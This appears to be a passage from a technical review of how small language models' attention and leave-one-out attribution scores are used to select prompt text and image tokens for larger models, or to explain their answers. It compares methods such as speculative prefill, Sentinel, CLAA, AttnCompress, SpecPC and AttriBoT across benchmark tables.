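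On RULER, DeepSeek-V3 did better with text selected by Llama 3.1 8B than with the full prompt and a compressed KV cache. It scored 93.4 when Llama had reduced the prompts from 128,000 tokens to 16,000, and 80.0 with the full prompts. The researchers compressed the cache because the full prompts didn't fit in their hardware's memory, and they acknowledge that this can discard information needed for retrieval. On the hardest retrieval task, the model scored 96.8 with the selected text and only 32.2 with the full prompt. The comparison doesn't show that selected text would beat the full prompt with an uncompressed cache.

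The score of 96.8 is still impressive, because a random eighth of the text would rarely contain the answer. The score on the same task was only 76.4 when Qwen3-4B selected the text, so the choice of draft model can matter even for retrieval.

Neither Liu and colleagues nor *Cross-Family Speculative Prefill* reports how the target model performs with random chunks or the most recent ones. LongBench v2 needs such a control, though RULER's retrieval tasks hardly do. A fair version would keep the question and fill the rest of the prompt with random chunks. If Llama 3.1 8B also scored 29% with those, the draft model's attention would have contributed nothing.

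Good answers also don't show that a draft model ranks tokens as the target model would. *CLAA* (McDanel, Li and Khaitan, 2026) proposes a more direct test, which compares a method's ranking of the prompt tokens with the attention they receive from the model's complete answer.

### Why a draft with dissimilar attention can still work

A Llama model can select useful text for a Qwen or DeepSeek model, even though the attention weights of Llama and Qwen models have a cosine similarity of only about 0.56. Choosing useful chunks requires far less agreement between models than matching attention weights does.

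Suppose a prompt has six tokens in three chunks of two, and the second chunk consists of "Lyon" and a full stop. The small model gives the full stop a weight of 0.75, the large model gives "Lyon" a weight of 0.75, and both give 0.05 to each of the other tokens. The cosine similarity between the two models' weights is 0.15. If we add up the weights in each chunk, we get 0.10, 0.80 and 0.10 for both models, so the cosine similarity is 1.

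In longer prompts, the exact ranking of the chunks doesn't matter much. If the method keeps 10 chunks out of 100, it keeps the one with the answer whether that chunk ranks first or tenth. The two models also don't need matching heads, because a single head in the draft model can give a chunk a high score.

In speculative prefill, the draft model's attention weights only determine which text the target model receives. The target model then computes its own attention weights for that text, so an error in the draft model's selection has little effect unless it removes something important. By contrast, when researchers replaced a large model's attention weights with those of a small model, errors in early layers could build up through the later ones.

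However, the target model can't recover anything the draft model has dropped. Gao and colleagues found that small models give little weight to some subtle clues that larger models pick up. If such a clue is in a chunk with nothing else the draft model weights heavily, the target model never receives it.

### Training a probe on the small model's attention

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sentinel*, don't use a fixed rule such as the maximum over heads. They train a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal values, to predict from the attention weights whether a sentence is useful. The language model itself stays unchanged. Its default version is Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has 336 heads. The score of a sentence s is

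σ(Σ wₕ aₕ(s) + b)

Here aₕ(s) is the share of head h's attention to the document that goes to s, measured at the last position of the prompt. The coefficient wₕ can be positive or negative, b is a constant, and σ converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1.

Zhang and colleagues' probe resembles AT2, which also learns a coefficient for each head. Cohen-Wang and colleagues train AT2 on what happens when they remove parts of the text, whereas Zhang and colleagues train their probe on question datasets that mark where the answer is. They use only questions that a model answers well with the text and badly without it, and they shuffle the sentences so that the probe can't rely on their order.

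The selected sentences then go to a larger model, the reader. The table shows average scores on 12 LongBench tasks with Qwen2.5-7B as the reader. It scores 12.2 without any document and 36.3 with the full document.

| Share of the document kept | Raw attention of the 0.5B model | Probe on the same attention |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23.5 | 35.0 |
| 20% | 28.2 | 35.3 |
| 30% | 30.3 | 35.5 |
| 50% | 32.9 | 36.4 |

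At a keep rate of 10%, raw attention preserves 47% of the benefit of having the document, and the probe preserves 95%. A very small model's attention therefore contains nearly all the information needed to find the right sentences, but simply combining the heads loses much of it. The difference is much smaller at 50%, because even a poor ranking usually keeps the important sentences, so tests with high keep rates are easy to pass.

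Some of the heads with the most negative coefficients attend almost entirely to attention sinks or the question. When Zhang and colleagues set all negative coefficients to zero, the score with 2,000 tokens of selected text fell only from 35.9 to 34.7. Raw attention scored 28.7, so most of the improvement over it must come from giving more weight to the useful heads.

They also include a control that studies of speculative prefill lack. For 100 questions about scientific papers, they kept only 256 tokens of each paper and measured how well the reader's answers matched the correct ones. The score was 29.6 when the probe had selected sentences for the right question, 6.9 when it had selected them for another question about the same paper, and 3.2 when the instruction was to summarize. So the selection depends on the question, and the reader can't answer well from just any part of the right document.

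The family of the small model made little difference. The researchers trained a separate probe for each of 11 models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. With 2,000 tokens of selected text, the Qwen2.5-7B reader scored between 34.9 and 37.3 across the 11 probes. Text selected using the attention of Llama 3.2 1B, a smaller model from another family, worked as well as text selected using the reader's own attention, with scores of 36.7 and 36.5. This is much better evidence for selection across families than the 8B results on LongBench v2, because most of these tasks are not multiple-choice and the reader scored far higher than it did without a document.

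A stronger reader depends more on the quality of the selection. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 43.1 with the full documents. With 2,000 selected tokens, it scored 40.8 when the probe used the 0.5B model and almost 43.1 when the probe used Llama 3.1 8B. The loss with the 0.5B model was largest on questions about stories, where the score fell from 38.7 to 29.5.

These results don't show which sentences the reader would have used if given the full document. The probe learns to find sentences that the datasets mark as evidence, but the reader could rely on others. Training the probe on how the reader's output changes when text is removed from its prompt would address this more directly.

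### Selecting parts of an image

Vision-language models, which process images as well as text, convert an image into hundreds or thousands of tokens, many of which show only background and can be removed. In *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2024), a 2B model from the InternVL2 family chooses image tokens for the family's 26B model.

The 2B model answers the question first. The method then scores each image token by adding up the attention it receives from the question and the answer, over all of the 2B model's heads and layers. The 26B model starts with all the image tokens and drops the low-scoring ones at a certain layer. In the strictest setting, it drops 95% of them at the second of its 48 layers, which leaves an average of 9% of the image tokens per layer.

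| | Average score on 11 tests, relative to the 26B model |
|---|---|
| 26B model with 64% of the image tokens | 100.1% |
| 26B model with 35% | 98.4% |
| 26B model with 9% | 89.6% |
| 2B model alone, with all image tokens | 87.3% |

The large model does almost as well with a third of the image tokens as with all of them. With 9%, it does hardly better than the small model that chose them, and on questions about charts the 2B model alone scores higher, 76.2 compared with 73.0. At that point it would be simpler to use the small model's answer, and the researchers do this for easy questions. The large model doesn't run if the small model is confident and its answer remains likely after most of the image tokens are removed.

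The small model selects tokens nearly as well as the large model does. On three of the tests, with 9% of the image tokens, the 26B model reached 92.6% of its full score when the 2B model chose the tokens and 94.4% when it chose them itself using attention from all its layers. When it used attention from a single layer, it reached only 48.4%. The large model's attention is a good guide only if the method combines many layers, which requires running the whole model first and takes much more compute than getting a small model's attention.

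Replacing the 2B model with a 1B or 4B model, each built on a different developer's language model, gave 93.4% and 91.7% respectively. As with text, neither size nor family seems to matter much. But InternVL2 models of all sizes divide an image in the same way, so their image tokens correspond one to one, which makes it easier to transfer a selection between them than between text models with different tokenizers.

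The main results of Zhao and colleagues don't include a comparison with random selection of image tokens. This would be a tough control, because neighbouring parts of an image often show the same thing. *RI-Prune* (2026) includes this comparison for questions about several images, and two established methods, FastV and VisionZip, were only slightly better than random selection. FastV uses attention from a single layer of the large model, which did badly in Zhao and colleagues' comparison, so a small model's attention from all layers might do better.

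The source of the attention within a vision-language model also matters. Takezoe, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *LearnPruner* that the vision encoder has attention sinks, which draw attention away from the important objects. But text-to-image attention in the middle layers of the language model was a useful guide for choosing image tokens.

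## How close is a small model's token ranking to the large model's own?

Small models overlap only moderately with a large model in which parts of a prompt get the most attention. In a study of software agents, they shared 55 to 64% of the most-attended tenth with a 30B model. They match much more closely in how much the answer depends on each sentence, which researchers measure by removing the sentence. Within one model family, these effects correlated at 0.88 to 0.94. Removal is the more direct test of which tokens a model uses, although a few obviously relevant sentences probably account for much of that correlation.

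### The answer-informed oracle

Before a large model has answered, any ranking of its prompt tokens is a guess about what it will attend to. McDanel and colleagues therefore built a reference ranking from the finished answer, which they call the answer-informed oracle:

1. The large model reads the whole prompt and writes its complete answer.
2. For each answer token, every prompt token gets its highest attention score in any layer or head.
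3. These scores are averaged over the answer and smoothed over neighbouring tokens.

Speculative prefill combines attention in nearly the same way, but takes it from a draft model and only eight written tokens.

According to the pseudocode, the oracle uses scores from before the softmax, which are hard to compare between heads. Suppose one head gives three tokens scores of 5, 5 and 5, and another gives them 4, 0 and 0. The first head spreads its attention evenly, while the second puts 96% of its weight on the first token. Each token's highest score across the two heads is 5, so the second head's clear preference for the first token is lost.

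McDanel and colleagues used Spearman's rho to compare several methods with the oracle at each layer. Rankings from a single layer of the large model were unstable. Their agreement with the oracle was poor in the first few layers and dropped sharply at some later ones. The researchers' method, CLAA, therefore takes each token's highest score across four consecutive layers, using attention from the last eight prompt tokens. The model runs the full prompt through the first 16 of its 32 layers, then continues with only the top-scoring tokens.

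They also measured how well Llama 3.1 8B answers with the tokens each method selects. The table shows average scores on LongBench. The full prompt scores 49.32.

| Source of the ranking | 10% kept | 20% kept | 40% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 47.83 | 48.39 | 48.88 |
| CLAA | 47.13 | 48.12 | 48.72 |
| FastKV (one layer of the 8B model) | 46.81 | 47.33 | 47.68 |
| Speculative prefill (Llama 3.2 1B) | 41.99 | 44.57 | 46.55 |
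| GemFilter (one layer of the 8B model) | 37.59 | 42.29 | 45.11 |

The researchers conclude that the 1B draft model "poorly predicts" which tokens the 8B model will attend to.

### Does the 1B model really rank tokens badly?

These scores depend on more than the quality of the ranking. With CLAA and FastKV, the 8B model processes every token in half of its layers, so the tokens it keeps can contain information from those it later drops. With speculative prefill, the 8B model never processes the dropped tokens.

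GemFilter is a fairer comparison because it ranks tokens with the 8B model's own attention but then, like speculative prefill, starts again with only the selected tokens. The 1B draft model scores higher than GemFilter at all three keep rates. But GemFilter is a weak baseline because it uses attention from only one layer and one token. The result also doesn't hold for every target model. With Llama 3.2 3B and 10% of the tokens kept, GemFilter scored 35.20 and the 1B draft model scored 34.06.

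The best control would give the 8B model only the oracle's top tokens from the first layer on. It is unclear whether McDanel and colleagues did this. Their settings list the same pruning layer for the oracle as for CLAA, but their pseudocode restarts the model on the shortened prompt. If the pseudocode is right, the 8B model can do well with a tenth of the prompt, and the draft model's deficit of almost 6 points is mostly due to its ranking.

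About 40% of the gap between CLAA and the 1B draft model at the lowest keep rate comes from one task, which is to identify which of many numbered paragraphs a summary describes. CLAA scored 99.5, GemFilter 87.5 and the draft model 66.1. GemFilter and the draft model method both start again on a shortened prompt, so the draft model's lower score seems to come from a worse ranking. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two passages, the draft model scored 54.3 and CLAA 53.8.

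The direct comparison of rankings also gives mixed results. McDanel and colleagues say the draft model's agreement with the oracle depends on the task. In another test that hides a fact in a long text, the draft model consistently missed facts in the second half. A 1B model's ranking clearly has gaps that matter on some tasks, but it would be too sweeping to call the match poor overall.

The oracle consists of attention scores, so it is not a ground truth for what the 8B model uses. It also isn't a strict upper limit, since CLAA beat it on five of the 16 tasks at the lowest keep rate.

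### Ranking blocks of text for a software agent

*AttnCompress* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) directly compares small models' rankings with a large model's. It studies agents that fix bugs by repeatedly running commands and reading the results. These results fill most of the agent's prompt, so the method divides them into blocks, such as a function or an error message, and uses a small model to choose which to keep. A block's score is the average attention its tokens receive in the small model's last layer from the marker that opens the agent's next message.

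The researchers compared five small models' rankings of the blocks with Qwen3-Coder-30B's on 200 bug-fixing tasks. They also had each small model choose the blocks for an agent, either Qwen3-Coder-30B or Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and counted how many of the tasks the agent solved.

| Small model | Spearman's rho | Top-10% overlap | Top-20% overlap | Solved, Qwen agent | Solved, Gemini agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
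| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 43.5% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 44.5% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 46.5% | 72.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 45.0% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 45.5% | 71.5% |
| Full history | – | – | – | 46.5% | 72.5% |

(The text of the paper gives Llama's top-20% overlap as 0.64.)

The overlaps are well above the 10% and 20% expected by chance. Llama's overlaps are 0.59 and 0.54 after correction for chance. But the researchers don't report how much of this agreement comes from patterns that all models share, such as attending to recent text. Agreement is also easier to reach on blocks than on individual tokens, because averaging over a block removes much of the noise.

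Model family makes little difference to the overlaps. In the top 10% of tokens, the Llama and Gemma rankings overlap with the Qwen agent's as much as the best small Qwen model's ranking does. A larger model doesn't help either, since Qwen3-8B has the lowest overlap.

Closer agreement with the large model didn't lead to more solved tasks. Qwen3-8B had the lowest top-10% overlap but the best results with both agents, while Qwen3-1.7B had the highest rho and the worst results with the Qwen agent. These differences may be due to chance. When Zeng and colleagues repeated the test five times with Qwen3-4B choosing the blocks, the share of solved tasks ranged from 40.5% to 46.5%, a range that includes the results of all five small models.

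The number of solved tasks is also a lenient measure of a ranking, because an agent that is missing information can open the file again. When the researchers dropped 75% of the older tokens at random, the Gemini agent still solved 67% of the tasks, though it needed more steps. But attention does seem to help. In a separate 100-task test, the Qwen agent solved 42 tasks when the blocks were chosen by attention and 35 when they were chosen at random.

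### Larger draft models and larger targets

*Draft-based Approximate Inference for LLMs* compares token importance scores from a small draft model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with those from a larger target model, Qwen2.5-14B. The scores were strongly correlated on 65 artificial prompts of 32,000 tokens. With larger draft models, the correlation was stronger and the target's answers improved.

This seems to contradict the results for software agents, but the scores here combine attention from many layers, while *AttnCompress* uses only the last layer. McDanel and colleagues found that rankings from single layers are unstable, so the low overlap of Qwen3-8B may reflect its last layer more than the whole model.

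*Draft-based Approximate Inference for LLMs* uses a selection method called SpecPC. SpecPC ignores the draft model's first eight layers, always keeps the end of the prompt, and selects the highest-scoring tokens and their neighbours. The table shows LongBench scores when SpecPC selects about 1,000 tokens.

| Target model | Draft model | Full prompt | Selected tokens | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
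| Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 47.3 | 43.7 | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 47.8 | 43.7 | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 49.2 | 45.3 | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 1B | 46.8 | 43.8 | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.2 1B | 50.0 | 48.4 | 97% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 50.0 | 46.5 | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 50.0 | 42.0 | 84% |

(The paper's setup section gives 14B as the size of the Qwen target in the main results. The results tables say 32B, and separate results for a 14B target appear in the appendix.)

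The same 0.5B model works about as well for a 72B target as for a 14B one, so a larger size gap doesn't seem to make its ranking less useful.

McDanel and colleagues tested the same pair of Llama models, 1B and 8B. Here the 8B model keeps 93% of its score with SpecPC and 92% with speculative prefill. In their test, it kept 85% with a tenth of the tokens, or 88% without the two artificial tasks that the other study leaves out. The studies use different numbers of tokens and different samples of questions, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that the 1B model is better than McDanel and colleagues' verdict implies.

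Model family matters more here than in the study of software agents. Ranking tokens with Qwen2.5-0.5B preserves 91% of the score of a 32B Qwen model but only 84% of the score of Llama 3.1 70B. Llama's score falls most on questions about a single document (from 55.0 to 36.7) and about several documents (from 47.1 to 36.4), but rises slightly on code. The researchers attribute the loss to differences in attention between families. Converting token scores from one tokenizer to the other could also contribute, though it evidently does little harm on code.

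Passing on the draft model's text instead of its attention avoids most of this problem. In SpecKV, another method from the same paper, the large model reads the small model's draft answer and uses its own attention to decide which entries to keep in its KV cache. With Llama 3.1 70B as the target, SpecKV scored 48.8 with drafts from Llama 3.2 3B and 48.3 with drafts from Qwen2.5-0.5B. However, SnapKV, which uses no draft, scored 47.8, so the choice of draft model had little room to affect the score.

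Drafts from a small model bring the predicted token ranking closer to the large model's own. For summaries of up to 512 tokens, the researchers compared SpecKV's importance scores with those computed from the answer that Qwen2.5-32B actually wrote. The correlation rose steadily with the length of the draft from Qwen2.5-0.5B, and even a 32-token draft helped.

### Removing text

Attention scores can't settle which tokens a model uses, because a token can get a lot of attention without affecting the answer. Leave-one-out attribution measures the effect on the answer itself. If a model gives response R to question Q about context C, the score of a sentence s is

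log p(R | Q, C) − log p(R | Q, C without s)

The score is large if the response becomes much less likely without the sentence. It is negative if the response becomes more likely.

Suppose a prompt has three sentences and asks where the meeting is, and the large model answers "Lyon". The table shows how likely each model is to give that answer after one sentence is removed. (The numbers are invented.)

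| Removed sentence | Large model: probability | Score | Small model: probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | – | 0.60 | – |
| "Lunch is at noon." | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.03 |
| "The meeting is in Lyon." | 0.02 | 3.81 | 0.03 | 3.00 |
| "Bring a coat." | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.63 | −0.05 |

Both models depend on the second sentence, even though the small model is less sure of the answer.

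This is a more direct test than comparing attention because it changes the words in the prompt and measures the answer, so it covers everything the model does in between. It also makes models easier to compare because each sentence has one score per model. There are no attention heads to match or attention sinks to exclude, and the models can use different tokenizers.

The disadvantage is cost. A prompt with 41 sentences requires 41 additional runs of the large model.

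### Can a small model predict the effects of removal?

*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) estimated these scores with small models. The small model computes how likely the large model's answer is with and without each sentence, so it doesn't have to answer the question itself. If the large model answered "Lyon" and the small model would have answered "Paris", the small model can still measure how much the probability of "Lyon" falls when a sentence is removed.

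The large models were Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5-72B, and the small models came mainly from the same families. The researchers used about 1,000 questions from each of three datasets of questions about Wikipedia articles and scientific papers. On HotpotQA, where each question comes with about 41 sentences, the scores from Llama 3.1 8B had a Pearson correlation of 0.94 with those from the 70B model. For Llama 3.2 1B, the correlation was 0.88.

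Pearson correlation overstates this agreement because most sentences have almost no effect and a few have a very large one. In the example above, the two models disagree on the order of the two irrelevant sentences, but the correlation is 0.9997.

The researchers also looked at only the sentences with unusually large effects on the 70B model, identified by a statistical test for outliers. The 8B model's ten highest-ranked sentences included 85% of these, compared with about 24% expected for ten random sentences out of 41. The 8B model's ranking is therefore very informative, though it misses about one in seven of these sentences.

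A small model's removal scores can be a better guide to the large model than the large model's own attention. For one baseline, the researchers summed the attention weights each sentence received across all the large model's heads and layers. When the large model was Llama 3.1 70B, small models' removal scores gave a better trade-off between accuracy and compute than this baseline on all three datasets. For Qwen2.5-72B, attention did surprisingly well, and the small models had no clear advantage.

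Small models from other families also worked, but somewhat less well. The researchers tried Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B for the Llama target, and Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B for the Qwen target.

None of these tests compares a small model's attention with how removing tokens affects a large model. That comparison would most directly test whether small models' attention shows which tokens large models use.

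### How AttriBoT saves compute

The cost of a run is roughly proportional to a model's number of parameters, so the 8B model makes the removals about 9 times cheaper than the 70B model does, and the 1B model about 70 times. AttriBoT saves more in two other ways:

- *Reusing earlier work.* If the tenth sentence is removed, the key and value vectors for the first nine stay the same. In theory, reusing them halves the computation. In practice, it was 1.6 times as fast.
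- *Removing whole paragraphs first.* AttriBoT tests individual sentences only in the paragraphs with the largest effects. With ten paragraphs of four sentences each, testing the sentences of the top two takes 10 + 8 = 18 runs instead of 40, and the last eight use a much shorter text. This works because the effect of removing a paragraph is close to the sum of the effects of its sentences, with a correlation of 0.97.

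Together, these methods can be over 300 times as fast as using the large model to test the removal of every sentence. Scoring the sentences then takes about a thirtieth of the time the large model takes to write the answer. A more careful option is to narrow down the sentences with the small model and test the ones that remain with the large model.

AttriBoT has no guaranteed bound on its errors. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how many model calls are enough to estimate all the leave-one-out scores with a provable error bound, assuming the model meets a stability condition.

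### What the high correlations may hide

Some of the agreement probably comes from the questions rather than from similarity between the models. If only one sentence contains the answer, every model that can answer from the text must depend on that sentence. Consistent with this, AttriBoT's rankings matched the sentences that human annotators had marked as evidence better than they matched the large model's own removal scores. A useful baseline would be the correlation between two large models from different families. If that were also 0.94, the 8B model's score would be only weak evidence of something shared within its family.

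Models can also depend on the text to different degrees because they have learned different facts. Suppose a prompt includes an article about France and a question about the country's capital. A large model may answer correctly with or without the article, while a very small one may need it. The small model's removal scores would then highlight a sentence that the large model doesn't need.

*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) uses leave-one-out scores to separate these cases. It sets negative scores to zero and calculates each passage's share of the total. When there are four passages, a passage counts as support from the text if its share is at least 25%, and the paper assumes the model's own knowledge covers the rest. If the scores are 3.0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, only the first passage counts, because its share is 75%. But the rule gives the same result for scores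 of 0.003, 0.0005, 0.0005 and 0, even though removing any of those passages would hardly change the answer.

If two sentences state the same fact, both get low scores, because the model can still use one when the other is removed. Two models can therefore both have scores near zero for these sentences while relying on different ones. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel recommend deleting duplicates before scoring.

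### Explaining closed models

Small models can also estimate how removing tokens affects models that are available only through an API. Liu, Yu and colleagues used small models to explain GPT-4o's answers. They accepted a small model for a task only if its explanations compared well with GPT-4o's own on up to 50 examples, and they used it only where both models gave the same answer.

The savings depend on the task. Explaining GPT-4o with LIME became 8.7 times cheaper on average for movie reviews but only 3.4 times cheaper for exam questions, probably because small models get exam questions wrong more often and so disagree with GPT-4o. AttriBoT doesn't need the two models to agree, because the small model scores the large model's answer. But it needs that answer's exact wording, and its results for a closed model would be hard to check without many paid queries.

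In *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026) used models with 2 or 3 billion parameters to trace the actions of an agent running on GPT-4.1. If an auditor asks which policy led the agent to cancel a booking, the small model ranks the roughly 40 earlier steps in the conversation. The table shows how often the top-ranked step was the right one.

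| Small model | Leave-one-out | Gradient method |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 45% | 38% |
| Granite 3.3 2B | 32% | 57% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 34% | 54% |

The gradient method measures how strongly the small model's preference for the agent's action over an alternative responds to each token. It then gives more weight to tokens related to the auditor's question. It took 2 to 3 seconds per question, compared with 10 to 13 for leave-one-out.

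Both methods do far better than random guessing, which would be right about 2.5% of the time. But the right answers come from the benchmark's human-checked annotations, and nobody removed steps from GPT-4.1's input to see which ones affected its actions. The results show that small models can find the documented reason for an action, which may differ from what GPT-4.1 relied on.
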